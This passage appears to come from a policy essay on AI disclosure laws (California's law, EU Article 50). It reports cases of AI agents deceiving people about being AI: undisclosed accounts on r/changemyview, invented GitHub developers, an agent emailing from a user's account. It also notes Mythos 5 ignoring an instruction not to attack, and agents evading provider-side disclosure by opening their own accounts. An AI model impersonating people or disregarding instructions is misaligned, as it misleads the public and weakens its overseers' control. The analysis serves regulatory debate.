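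Neither law fits the cases of impersonation well. The Zurich researchers weren't selling anything or seeking votes, so California's law would probably not have covered their accounts even if every reader had lived there. The law would also be hard to apply to the invented developers on GitHub, because AISI did not intend its agent to mislead anyone. A law that depends on the user's intent can deter people who plan a deception, but it doesn't cover an operator whose agent unexpectedly deceives someone. Article 50 doesn't require intent, but a provider could argue that an agent built to attack a simulated network was never meant to interact with the public.

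Even when a duty clearly applies, it binds a company or a person, and the agent may still misstate what it is. A provider can train a model to identify itself and instruct it to do so in every conversation. But Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an explicit instruction not to attack, so an instruction to disclose could fail too. An operator who runs an open model can delete the instruction. Regulators can impose a penalty only after somebody discovers that an AI ran the account and finds out who was responsible. The rules of r/changemyview already banned undisclosed AI, and the moderators learned of the experiment because the researchers told them.

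An accurate label also leaves out who is responsible, as MJ Rathbun's did. Adler and colleagues note that US disclosure bills covered the use of AI but not the identity of the person using it.

A provider can make disclosure more reliable by having its software do it instead of the model. The software that sends an agent's emails could add a line to each one stating that an AI wrote it, whatever the model writes. This would have worked for the agent that wrote to a supplier from its user's account. It wouldn't work for an agent that opens its own email account in a browser, because those emails wouldn't pass through the provider's software.
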